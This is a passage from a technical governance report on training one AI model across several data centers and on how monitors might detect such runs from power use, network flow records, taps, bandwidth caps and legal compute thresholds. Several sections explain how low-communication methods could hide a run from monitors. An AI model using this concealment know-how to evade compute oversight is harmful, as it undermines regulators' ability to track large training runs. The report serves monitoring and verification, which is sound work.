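Exchanging results every H steps divides the total traffic by H, but each exchange still sends all its data at once. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) addressed this in three ways. They divided the model into fragments and synchronised them one at a time, let the chips keep training while a fragment was in transit, and cut each number in the exchange to 4 bits. They saw no sign that using 4-bit numbers worsened results in models of up to a billion parameters.

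In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, chips could spend 95% of their time calculating with a link of 1–5 Gbps, compared with the 300 Gbps needed for data parallelism.

The method needs more memory because each site has to keep the old parameters and the momentum. This would increase memory use by about 66%, but keeping most of the extra data in the servers' ordinary memory reduces the increase on the chips to about 2% for a 100-billion-parameter model.

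### The example with rare exchanges

If the trillion-parameter model's sites exchange one 4-bit number per parameter every 100 steps, each exchange is 4 terabits. A hundred steps take 500 seconds, so the average bandwidth is 4,000 gigabits / 500 seconds = 8 Gbps. That is 1/400 of the lower figure for synchronous training.

An 8 Gbps link is enough only if the traffic is steady. If the chips stopped to exchange the whole model at once, they would wait 500 seconds after every 500 seconds of work, and the run would take twice as long. Streaming avoids the wait by sending a hundredth of the model during each step.

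The largest tests also exchange data more often than this. Google's most recent version synchronises every fragment once in 24 steps, which would bring the example to about 33 Gbps at 4 bits. Stronger compression might reduce that further, but simple rounding seems to have reached its limit. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit exchanges raised the model's error by 0.09%, while 2-bit exchanges raised it by 32%.

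### How much worse the model gets

Synchronous data parallelism gives the same result wherever the chips are, apart from rounding. DiLoCo changes the training itself, so the model may come out worse. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) has the most systematic measurements. It compares models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters trained by both methods on the same amount of text, with 30 inner steps between DiLoCo's exchanges. The models are compared by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen.

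| Parameters | One copy | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

*Change in loss compared with data parallelism, from Charles and colleagues. Lower is better. Each copy could train at a different site.*

The penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger. The researchers predicted that with two copies, DiLoCo would do better than data parallelism above several billion parameters. When they trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo had the lower loss, as predicted, with less than a hundredth of the communication.

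Small increases in loss can take a lot of extra computing to offset, though. In the conventional runs, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took about 3.4 times as much computing and lowered the loss by 5.4%. At that rate, offsetting a 0.3% increase in loss would take about 6% more computing, and offsetting a 1.1% increase would take about 26% more.

The amount of extra computing also depends on the baseline. DiLoCo with one copy saves no communication, but it did better than data parallelism at every model size tested because the outer step helps even without splitting. A developer at a single site could use it too. Compared with one-copy DiLoCo, splitting the 2.4-billion-parameter run between two sites took about 6% more computing, and splitting it among eight took about 38% more. Both figures would be much lower for a frontier model if the trend with size continues, but the largest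 model in that comparison is hundreds of times smaller than the example.

Concealing a 200 MW run within a 6% daily swing in load takes about four 1 GW sites or 33 sites of 100 MW, with each site training its own copy of the model. Four copies are well within the tested range. Google has tested 16, with slightly worse results than with eight. A provider using dozens of small sites would go beyond the evidence on model quality, unless it grouped nearby sites and trained one copy synchronously across each group.

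### Decoupled DiLoCo

Earlier versions of DiLoCo still require all sites to reach each exchange together, so a failure at one can hold up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo removes that requirement. Each group of chips trains at its own pace and sends fragments to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program can update a fragment once enough groups have sent their versions, but it waits a little longer for slow groups if there is time. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more text.

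*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares Decoupled DiLoCo, using eight groups, with data parallelism. At 9 billion parameters, the Decoupled DiLoCo model averaged 68.0% on text tests, against 67.8% for data parallelism, and 55.3% on image tests, against 56.2%. When the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 50 times as much text, Decoupled DiLoCo went from slightly behind to slightly ahead.

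*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread over the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. It puts the bandwidth at 2–5 Gbps, which data centers can often get from existing internet connections. Each training step took about as long as it did with all the groups in one data center.

Douillard also reports that the run was more than 20 times faster than one using conventional synchronisation. This is weak evidence of how efficient a planned synchronous run would be, because the researchers gave both methods the minimum bandwidth available. They call the comparison "somewhat contrived" in their paper.

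Splitting a run this way can save time. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight separate groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a synchronous run that could drop failed chips and continue. Today's runs would gain much less, because the researchers chose a high failure rate and Google's Gemini 2.5 run reached 93% with synchronous training.

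Some of these features would make monitoring harder. Shared pauses are among the best signs that several sites are working on one synchronous run, but here the other groups keep working when one fails. In the 12-billion-parameter run, the chips also kept calculating throughout the exchange, so the exchange probably caused no regular dip in their power use.

Groups can also join and leave during the run, for example to use chips that are idle at night. In one test, doubling the number of groups for part of the run cut the training time by 25%. A site that took part only at night would not have the months-long rise in load that a monitor might look for.

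Another variant, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), allows small differences between the copies after each round. Chips spend less time waiting, and the results range from comparable to ordinary DiLoCo to closely matching it. Looser coordination also means that the sites' power records need not be as similar.

### The largest runs, compared with frontier training

Independent groups have trained larger models than those in Google's published tests, over ordinary internet connections. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on about one trillion tokens with chips on three continents. The company used DiLoCo, with copies of the model exchanging 8-bit values every 38 minutes. Each copy therefore had to send about 80 gigabits per exchange, an average of only 35 megabits per second, although the data went in short bursts.

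Covenant-72B (2026) is larger, with 72 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using a heavily compressed relative of DiLoCo that let participants join and leave over the internet. They found it competitive with models trained in one place with a similar amount of computing. That is encouraging for the method, but models from different developers also differ in their data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of splitting the run. The same limitation applies to INTELLECT-1.

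Distance seems to be less of an obstacle than scale. In November 2026 the company Core Automation carried out a training run across clusters about 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart. Light in fiber takes at least 72 ms to travel that distance one way, which hardly matters when the clusters exchange data minutes apart.

By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. By that rule, Google's 5-billion-parameter test on one trillion tokens took 3 × 10^22 FLOP, INTELLECT-1 about 6 × 10^22, and Covenant-72B about 5 × 10^23. A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 200 times larger than Covenant-72B's, and Grok 4's, by Epoch AI's estimate, was about 1,000 times larger than Covenant-72B's.

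Low-communication training has not been publicly proven at the scale a monitor would care about. Two facts suggest it would work. The loss of quality has shrunk with every increase in model size, and Google, which has the chips to try the method on a frontier model, is still developing it. But a large provider may not need it. If the provider already owns terabit links between its sites, synchronous training across them takes a few percent longer than training at one site and carries no risk to the model's quality.

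### Reinforcement learning needs less bandwidth

The bandwidth and efficiency figures so far are for pre-training, the hardest stage to divide. Epoch AI chose it as a worst case and expects much of the computing in a real run to go to generating synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which are easier to spread across data centers.

In reinforcement learning, some sites may only produce rollouts, which are the model's attempts at a task. These sites need a recent copy of the model and send back text and scores, but they never exchange gradients.

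A fresh copy of the trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter is 16 terabits. Sending one every ten minutes takes about 27 Gbps to each site, and sending one every hour takes 4.4 Gbps. At 100 bits per token, a site that produces a million tokens a second sends back only 0.1 Gbps. Refreshing the model less often means the attempts come from an older version of it, which can make them less useful for training.

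Generating rollouts and updating the model also suit different chips. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs rollouts in production on Amazon's Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips. It describes Trainium as historically strong at inference but a poorer fit for research on training. So a developer can use its inference chips for a large part of reinforcement learning, and has little technical reason to keep them at the same site as the chips that update the model.

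This kind of split is harder for a monitor to recognise than a divided pre-training run. A site that produces rollouts runs a finished copy of the model, much as it would for users, so its power draw probably has no training cadence. Only the site that updates the model would have one, and that site might do a small part of the total computing. A monitor who counted only the load with a training cadence could greatly underestimate the run's size.

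### The methods compared

| Method | Bandwidth for the trillion-parameter example | Extra time or computing | Largest demonstrated run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, data parallelism, nearby sites | 3.2–64 Tbps | 7% more time at about 200 km, or 30% with packet loss (simulations by Li and colleagues) | Frontier models, including Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs |
| Synchronous, data parallelism, distant regions | 3.2–67 Tbps at 1,000 km | At most 5% more time in Epoch AI's design; about 4% lower efficiency in NVIDIA's test | 340 billion parameters over 1,000 km, as a test |
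| Synchronous, pipeline parallelism between sites | At least 3.3 Tbps with batches of 63 million tokens | 10% more time at about 200 km, or 93% with packet loss (simulations by Li and colleagues) | 40 billion parameters on 128 GPUs, as a test |
| DiLoCo and close relatives | 8 Gbps with 4-bit exchanges every 100 steps | About 6% more computing with four copies and 26% with eight, at 2.4 billion parameters; probably less for larger models | Covenant-72B, about 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
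| Decoupled DiLoCo | 33 Gbps with 4-bit exchanges every 24 steps | Almost no extra time; similar quality up to 9 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters across four US regions |
| Reinforcement learning with remote rollouts | 4–27 Gbps to each site | Depends on how old a copy of the model the developer accepts | INTELLECT-2, with 32 billion parameters |

*Bandwidth figures are the author's calculations for 5-second steps. The extra computing for DiLoCo is the author's estimate from the losses that Charles and colleagues measured.*

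## What traffic between regions would reveal

Sites that train one model together have to exchange data, and that traffic is measurable. In the one-trillion-parameter example, a synchronous run sends about 35,000 terabytes a day in each direction, enough to stand out on most routes between two regions. Low-communication training sends about 86 terabytes a day, which could go unnoticed in the total traffic. The provider's records could still reveal the run, because they can show which machines were communicating and for how long.

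### Who can see the traffic

The cloud provider has the best view of traffic between regions because it runs its own network and can record every flow's two endpoints, start and end times, and size in bytes.

Simple byte counts are much less useful. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of one organization's cluster for developing language models, found that the switches' counters mixed the traffic of all jobs. During one measurement, a second job on six servers inflated the total. The counters also averaged traffic over 60 seconds, which smoothed out short bursts. With that averaging, a synchronous run with 5-second steps would look like a steady stream.

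A carrier that leases dark fiber to a cloud provider knows the route and the number of strands but doesn't handle the data, because the provider attaches its own equipment at both ends. A carrier that sells capacity on its own equipment can usually measure how much data passes, and when. The difference matters because, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* points out, large cloud companies could use the vast amount of unused fiber in the United States to train models over much greater distances.

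Outsiders can see construction, permits and purchases of cable or optical equipment. These indicate what a link could carry, but not what it is actually carrying. Microsoft announced its dedicated fiber between the Fairwater sites but did not name any model trained over it. A provider that reuses old cable may not need to build anything.

Encryption hides the content of traffic between sites from all of these observers, but generally not its volume, its timing or the places that the link connects. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), modern distributed systems encrypt this traffic, so it is unreadable when it passes the router at a data center's edge. Someone who taps the cable may be unable to tell which machines at each site are communicating, but the provider's flow records show this.

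### What a split run looks like on the network

A run divided by data parallelism sends almost the same amount of data at every exchange, because the number of parameters doesn't change during training. The traffic is equal in both directions and repeats for weeks or months between the same groups of chips.

Other traffic between regions rarely has all of these features. A backup goes mostly one way, and its size depends on how much has changed since the last one. Copying a data set to a new region ends when the copy is complete. Traffic from users rises and falls with the time of day.

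Training traffic inside a data center is regular enough that engineers can find faults by looking for small departures from the pattern. *FlowPulse* (2025) describes a system that does this separately at each switch. In preliminary tests, the system identified one faulty link that corrupted 1.5% of its data in a network with 32 lower-level switches. Long-distance links have longer delays and lose more packets, so the pattern there would be less exact, but the size of each exchange would stay the same.

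A site that joins a run late also needs a current copy of the model. The simulations in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* include the time to send that copy. For one trillion parameters at 16 bits each, the copy is 2 terabytes (TB). A one-way transfer of that size, followed by regular two-way exchanges, would be a reasonable sign that a site had joined.

Runs that divide the model's layers among sites are harder to recognise. Their traffic, called pipeline traffic, consists of many smaller messages. Its total volume depends on how much text the sites process and can be much smaller than that of data-parallel traffic. *MonkeyTree* (2026), a paper on relieving congestion in shared clusters, found that data-parallel traffic on the data center network was 7.5 times as large as pipeline traffic for a Llama model and 29.4 times as large for a GPT model. In the trillion-parameter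 example, the two are almost equal because the batches are very large.

None of these features shows that a provider is hiding anything. A declared run across two regions would have them too.

### What the size and interval say about the model

The size of an exchange gives a rough estimate of the number of parameters:

bytes per exchange = parameters × bits per number / 8.

The monitor can measure the size of an exchange but has to guess the number of bits sent per parameter. An exchange of 2 TB could come from one trillion parameters at 16 bits each, two trillion at 8 bits or four trillion at 4 bits.

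The interval between exchanges helps narrow this down. Exchanges every few seconds suggest synchronous training, for which 16 bits per number is a reasonable guess. If they are minutes apart, the run is more likely to be low-communication training, which can use 4-bit numbers. An exchange of 0.5 TB every 500 seconds is therefore more likely to come from a model with one trillion parameters than from one with 250 billion.

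If the monitor also has a power meter at the site, it can work out how many training steps the site takes between exchanges with other regions. If power rises and falls every 5 seconds and an exchange happens every 500 seconds, the site takes about 100 steps between exchanges. If the two intervals are equal, the site exchanges data after every step, which means the run is synchronous.

How a developer stores the model can distort the estimate. In Meta's production runs, chips in different buildings hold different parts of the parameters, so the links between buildings carry parameters as well as gradients. A monitor who assumed all this traffic was gradients would overestimate the model's size, perhaps by a factor of two or more. Li and colleagues describe an alternative in which each building keeps a full copy of the model and sends only gradients.

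Detailed records might also reveal something about the model's design. Li and colleagues estimate that each layer of a conventional model exchanges about

4H² + 3HF

numbers, where H is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token between layers) and F is the width of the larger calculation inside a layer. With H = 16,384 and F = 65,536, that is 4.3 billion numbers, or 8.6 gigabytes at 16 bits. A 2 TB exchange would then consist of about 230 such layers. Very fast readings might show the layers going out one by one, though software that groups several layers together would blur them.

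The monitor could learn much less from the traffic about the amount of computing. In a mixture-of-experts model, the sites exchange gradients for every parameter, but each token uses only some of the parameters. The model in Epoch AI's 10 GW design uses 4 trillion of its 72 trillion parameters per token, so an estimate based on the size of the exchange would be 18 times too high. The traffic also doesn't show how many tokens the sites processed. The monitor could better estimate the run's FLOP by using the traffic to identify which sites are working together and then measuring their power.

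### Daily volumes

A synchronous run with 5-second steps makes 17,280 exchanges a day. At 2 TB each, they total about 35 petabytes (PB) in each direction. Low-communication training that exchanges 0.5 TB every 500 seconds sends about 86 TB a day, 400 times less.

The best public figure for ordinary traffic comes from Google, whose Effingo service copies data between data centers for internal use and for cloud customers (Nawrot and Morton, *Effingo*, 2023). Google's Gary Illyes said Effingo moves about 14 TB a second (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Effingo*, 2024), or about 1,200 PB a day. He said this data includes search indexes and possibly people's photos. Meta and Microsoft don't seem to have published comparable totals.

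| Method, for one trillion parameters | Size of each exchange | Interval | Daily volume each way | Compared with Effingo's daily total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, 16-bit | 2 TB | 5 seconds | 35 PB | 2.9% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit, every 24 steps | 0.5 TB | 2 minutes | 360 TB | 0.03% |
| Low-communication, 4-bit, every 100 steps | 0.5 TB | 500 seconds | 86 TB | 0.007% |
| Reinforcement learning, copies of the model sent to a remote site | 2 TB, one way | 10 minutes to 1 hour | 48–288 TB, one way | 0.004–0.024% |

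*Author's calculation. Counting both directions doubles the first three percentages.*

The synchronous run would be easier to notice than these percentages suggest, because Effingo's total covers the whole company while the run's traffic is concentrated on one route. If Google's copies were spread evenly over 100 routes, each route would carry about 12 PB a day. The synchronous run would add 69 PB in both directions combined, almost six times the route's existing traffic. Low-communication training would add 0.17 PB, or 1.4%, which ordinary changes in traffic could easily hide. Real routes differ a lot in size, and Effingo is only one source of traffic, so the percentages would be lower on a busy route.

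Training traffic can also be compared with the traffic from serving users. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chip serving a language model can produce 2,000 tokens a second and that sending each token separately adds about 200 bytes of packaging. A site with 100,000 such chips working at that rate would send out about 3.5 PB a day. The synchronous run would send ten times that amount, and the low-communication run only 2.5% of it. The 3.5 PB is close to a maximum, because few sites are fully busy all day and some responses put several tokens in one message.

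Detection also depends on whether training has its own network. Microsoft's AI Wide Area Network carries no ordinary cloud traffic, so even 86 TB a day might be noticeable there if little else was running. Google, by contrast, has combined its two wide-area networks into one, partly to meet the demands of cloud and AI work, according to *GGN* (Alimi, Balkanay and colleagues, 2026). A monitor who could measure only the total traffic on that network would have to find the run among everything else Google sends.

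### Recognising training jobs in network records

A cloud provider can learn a lot about a customer's training job without looking at the code or the data. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented example, a system that Alibaba Cloud uses to find network faults. Alibaba's engineers wanted to know which network cards in a job communicate with each other, so they could test only those connections. For privacy reasons they couldn't look inside customers' software, so they inferred the pairs from how much data passed through each card every second.

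The traffic comes in bursts at the end of each training step, which typically takes about 30 seconds on this service. The system measures the frequencies in each card's traffic and groups cards with similar patterns. Cards in the same group probably do the same work for different copies of the model. Small delays between the groups show the order of the layers, since the same burst comes slightly sooner on chips with earlier layers.

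The method works on a service with more than 40,000 GPUs, where two ordinary servers were enough to process data from about 2,000 training jobs at once. Over six months, it found 4,816 network failures. Of its alarms, 98.2% were real (precision), and it found 99.3% of the real failures (recall).

Those rates are for network failures, not for recognising training. Alibaba also already knew which machines belonged to each job, because customers had requested them. A monitor looking for a split run may have the harder task of working out that two apparently separate jobs are parts of one run.

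The same idea might still help with that task. If a provider divides a run by data, each site holds complete copies of the model, so the network cards at one site should show the same burst pattern as their counterparts at the other. Liu and colleagues didn't test this between data centers, and unrelated jobs could look alike because customers tend to request standard numbers of GPUs, such as 128, 512 or 1,024.

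Duration would rule out most false matches. More than half of the containers (the isolated software environments that run customers' jobs) lasted less than an hour, and the longest that Liu and colleagues plotted ran for about 19 days. A pair of jobs that kept the same pattern and exchanged data for 100 days would be very unusual on a service like this, though less so on a cluster reserved for a large AI developer.

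### Network taps

A monitor who doesn't trust the provider's records could install a network tap, a device that copies or measures the data passing through a cable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers taps at several levels. Tapping the connections of individual chips would reveal the most, but it would be harder because those connections carry terabytes a second and often use proprietary technology. Taps on the links between servers or racks would be easier to install but less informative.

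The volume of data would make it hard to record the traffic at every level. A tap on a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep random samples or analyze the data as it passes. On the link between two sites in the synchronous example, traffic in either direction would fill the same drive in 2.5 seconds or less. But a tap could look for signs of a split run without keeping the content. It could count the bytes sent in each direction every second, and those counts would fit on an ordinary computer.

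A monitor would need to read the content of the traffic to know whether the data are gradients. The provider would have to disclose some encryption keys under controlled conditions or turn off encryption between the chips. Even then, using such data to check that a cluster ran only the work its operator declared is an unsolved problem, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to check the content later without giving it to the monitor. A device on every link between a data center and the outside world, including the company's other sites, would calculate a hash of the data, a short code that changes if the data change. The device would send only the hash to the monitor, and the provider would keep the data. If the monitor later challenged a hash, the provider would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility and show that the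 declared work had produced them.

The monitor wouldn't have to check everything. If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance that k random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

With f at 0.1%, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance. Such checks could make faint traffic much easier to find. Suppose a low-communication run accounts for 2.5% of the data leaving a site, as in the comparison with user traffic, and the provider has declared it as something else. If the records are equal in size, about 130 checks would give the same 96% chance of picking one that belongs to the run.

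That calculation assumes that the secure facility can recognise a false record. Cankaya and colleagues designed the scheme for sites that serve language models, where the facility can rerun the model and compare the answers. A general cloud site also sends out customers' files, many of which the customers have encrypted themselves, and no one could reproduce those by rerunning a model. Storage would also be difficult, because for a declared synchronous run the provider might have to keep 3.5 exabytes of exchanges in each direction over 100 days, unless the rules let it keep less.

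Nobody has yet tested the device in hardware, and it works only if the data center has no other connection to the outside. The researchers estimate that in the worst case, a provider with 200,000 chips could still leak about 40 megabits per second through it. The low-communication example needs 200 times that rate.

### Limits on bandwidth

A regulator could also restrict how much data leaves a group of chips, so that the chips can't take part in a large run. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each group of 128 chips has fast internal connections but can send and receive only 1 megabit per second. Inspectors could check the equipment with visits and cameras, without seeing the model or the data.

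The idea depends on text taking up very little data. For Llama 3.1 405B, a group of 128 chips has to exchange 131 gigabytes a second in ordinary data-parallel training, which is about 1.5 million times the roughly 85 kilobytes a second it needs to receive text from users.

Low-communication training removes most of that margin. Scher and Thiergart assume that a developer could exchange data a hundredth as often and compress it a hundredfold, which lowers the required transfer rate to about 13 megabytes a second. That is still about 150 times what the text needs, and a limit of 1 megabit per second would make each exchange take about 100 times too long. But better compression would narrow the gap further. The limit would also do little to slow a run that spends most of its computing on generating data, because the chips generating the data send out mainly text.

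A limit of 1 megabit per second would also mean that loading the model onto the chips takes about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing a fast connection for short periods, for example every 48 hours. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues discuss building a similar restriction into the hardware, with encrypted connections that limit how many chips can work together (*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025).

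Limits on small groups suit chips that a provider has set aside for serving users, but not a cloud site where customers can train models, because ordinary training needs fast connections between hundreds or thousands of chips. The regulator could instead cap the traffic leaving the whole site, but choosing a level would be hard. With the packaging that Cankaya and colleagues describe, 100,000 busy chips send users about 320 gigabits per second (Gbps). A cap at that level would rule out the synchronous example, which needs at least 3,200 Gbps, but would easily allow a low-communication run at 8 Gbps.

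Without the packaging, the same text would take only 3.4 Gbps, at 17 bits per token. A cap between 3.4 and 8 Gbps would then slow the low-communication run without affecting users. But the provider would have to add the packaging outside the capped part of the network and make separate arrangements for images, video and new copies of models. A provider might accept this at a site that only serves text, but probably not at a general cloud site.

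### Whether saving bandwidth also hides the run

The method that saves the most bandwidth also leaves the least traffic to detect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google's 12-billion-parameter test across four regions used 236 times less bandwidth than synchronous training. A carrier, or anyone else who can measure only traffic volume, could miss a run that would be obvious if it were synchronous. Streaming makes the run even harder to detect, because it replaces a burst every few minutes with a small, steady flow.

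The saving matters less to someone with flow records, because they can ignore most other traffic. Chips in one region have few ordinary reasons to exchange data with chips in another for months. A steady 8 Gbps between two such groups would total about 8.6 PB in each direction over 100 days. Someone searching for long-lasting, two-way flows between AI chips could find it even on a route that carries more than 8.6 PB every day.

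Some ways of organising a run can make this search less effective. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the chips send their results to a program on ordinary processors, so the records might not show any direct connection between chips in different regions. The traffic would look more like that of a job saving its progress to a remote server. It would still go both ways, though, whereas a job normally retrieves its saved progress only after a failure.

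Traffic from remote reinforcement learning is different because full copies of the model go out and mostly text comes back. A provider also sends copies of finished models to the sites that serve users, but it would have little reason to send a new 2 TB version every hour for weeks.

An operator can alter the timing of exchanges, so a monitor shouldn't rely on exchanges occurring at regular intervals. The provider's records would still show the total amount of data, the endpoints and how long the connection lasted. Its scheduling and billing systems would show who had reserved the chips at each site. Google's engineers describe transfers that compete for bandwidth under several kinds of quotas, according to GIXtools' *Google's scientists lift lid on Effingo at Sigcomm 2024* (2024). A team that wanted to send petabytes between regions would therefore probably need an allocation, which may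 leave another record inside the company.

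## What a monitor needs in order to count several sites as one run

The EU and California both count all the computing that goes into a model, wherever the chips are, so dividing a run among sites doesn't exempt it. Showing that the sites are working on the same run is harder. For a run of 10^27 FLOP on four large campuses, power readings from all four might be enough if the training is synchronous. For low-communication training, the monitor would also need records of the links between the campuses.

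### What the legal thresholds count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it puts extra duties on the developer. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) gives a formula for estimating the total from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U.

Here N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is the maximum speed of one chip and U is the utilisation. The formula has no term for location, so a developer that trained one model on four campuses would have to count the chips on all of them.

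The guidelines also cover work that is divided more loosely. If a developer trains several models separately and then merges their parameters, the computing used to train each one counts toward the total. So does the computing used to generate training data that isn't public, including data the developer discards. A site that only produced attempts for reinforcement learning would presumably count too, even though its power draw probably has no training cadence.

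California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The law has no separate test for sites or clusters.

Both laws depend on the developer's own figures. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP might have taken 1.04 × 10^25. California's Department of Technology must review the state law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and consider whether outsiders could verify which models and developers they cover.

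The United States also briefly had a rule about clusters, Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP and owners to report large computing clusters and their locations. A cluster qualified if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", had network connections of over 100 Gbps and could together perform 10^20 operations a second. Linked sites therefore counted as separate clusters, however fast the connection between them.

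That wording mattered most for cloud providers. The order called for rules requiring them to report foreign customers' large training runs. Until officials set other conditions, the rules would cover only models trained on a co-located cluster of that size with more than 10^26 FLOP. A foreign customer's run could arguably have been exempt if it spanned several sites.

The Commerce Department's draft reporting rule, in the Federal Register (2024), left out the words about co-location. It covered machines "transitively connected by data center networking" of more than 300 Gbps, with a combined maximum of more than 10^20 operations a second. Machines are transitively connected if a chain of fast links joins them through other machines. Two sites might therefore form one cluster, but the draft leaves unclear whether a long-distance link counts as data center networking. If it does, the sites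 could be joined by the link for a synchronous run of a trillion-parameter model, at 3.2 Tbps or more, but not by the 8 Gbps link for a low-communication run.

Neither US rule is in force. The executive order ended on January 20, 2025, according to *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* from NIST, the US standards agency. A later order in the Federal Register (2025) required officials to review everything the government had done under the first one. AGORA's database entry for the draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), lists it as not finalized.

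| Rule | Threshold | What it covers | Effect of splitting a run | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | One model's total training | None; all sites count | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | One model's total training, including later changes | None; all sites count | Enacted 2025 |
| Order 14110, models | 10^26 FLOP | One model's total training | None; all sites count | Rescinded 2025 |
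| Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 operations a second | Machines in one data center, linked at over 100 Gbps | Each site is a separate cluster | Rescinded 2025 |
| Draft rule, clusters | Over 10^20 operations a second | Machines linked at over 300 Gbps | Unclear | Not finalized |

A cluster threshold is useful for listing the sites that could hold a large run, but it is a poor way to find the run. On recent chips, the threshold of 10^20 operations a second takes about 50 MW. At 30% utilisation, a cluster of that size completes 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so a cluster just below the threshold could train a model well above the order's model threshold. A 1 GW campus full of such chips has 20 times the threshold capacity, and its owner would have to report it whether or not it was part of a split run.

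As of 2026, the law doesn't seem to address training runs that span several sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which surveyed the main policies in the EU, the US and the UK in April, found no independent technical means of checking whether developers had disclosed every relevant run or had avoided a threshold by distributing their training. The survey doesn't cover every bill proposed this year, so a newer one could address such runs.

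### Detecting compute structuring

A developer could try to avoid a threshold by dividing a run into jobs that each look too small to report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider three ways to do this. The developer might run the jobs one after another, each continuing from the partly trained model the last one produced. It might run them at the same time, under different accounts or with different cloud companies, and have them exchange updates. Or it might disguise a training job as something else, such as a weather simulation. A run split among sites is a case of jobs running at the same time.

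Seferis and Fist's detection method uses records that cloud companies mostly keep already, including which chips a customer reserved, for how long, and how much data moved between servers. For each job, the company calculates the total number of operations, the number per second and the bandwidth between servers. A job counts as training if it exceeds the thresholds for all three or if the customer declares it as training. It counts as potential training if it exceeds only one or two. To catch the pieces of a 10^26 FLOP run, they suggest setting the threshold for a single job at around 10^24 FLOP.

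The next step is to add up a customer's flagged jobs if they ran in sequence, or if they ran in parallel and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, someone inspects the jobs.

The speed limit is meant to stop a developer from simply training more slowly. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a frontier model would take at least three years to train, by which time others would have overtaken it. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, the limit would be about 10^18 operations a second, which takes about 1.8 MW on recent chips. A 1 GW campus has room for more than 500 jobs of that size, so inspectors at a large cloud provider could have to examine many ordinary jobs.

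The limit on data exchange is also hard to set. Seferis and Fist would multiply the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then lower the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. In the trillion-parameter example, a synchronous run exchanges about 3,500 PB in each direction over 100 days, and a low-communication run exchanges 8.6 PB. The low-communication run would exceed a limit set a thousand times below the synchronous total (3.5 PB), but not one set a hundred times below it (35 PB).

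Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical unless the jobs can train almost independently. Their best argument is that a disguise can add activity but can't remove the computing that the training needs. They didn't test the method on real or simulated records, though, and some of their premises look weaker now. They treat any data exchange between a training job and the outside world as suspicious, but Google and Meta openly train across data centers. They note that developers had tried low-communication training only on models of up to about a billion parameters, but it has since been used to train Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion.

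A more basic problem arises when the cloud provider is training its own model. The method relies on the provider to report on its customers, but in this case the records come from the company that the monitor is checking.

### Why one provider's sites are easier to join up

A single provider has one scheduling system, one billing system and one network covering all its sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A 10^27 FLOP run takes about 180 million chip-hours on recent chips, which one provider could add up across any number of sites.

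If the customer splits the run among several providers, a regulator would have to match the customer's identity, the dates of the jobs and the traffic between them, possibly across several countries. The individual jobs would also be harder to recognise as AI training. Classifiers that use provider records have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, according to the same survey, but their accuracy falls when a developer splits the training among providers. Researchers haven't systematically tested them against deliberate evasion.

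A single provider could falsify all the records at once. If several companies ran the sites, one company's false records might conflict with another's true ones. So the monitor needs at least some measurements that the provider doesn't control.

### What the monitor should request

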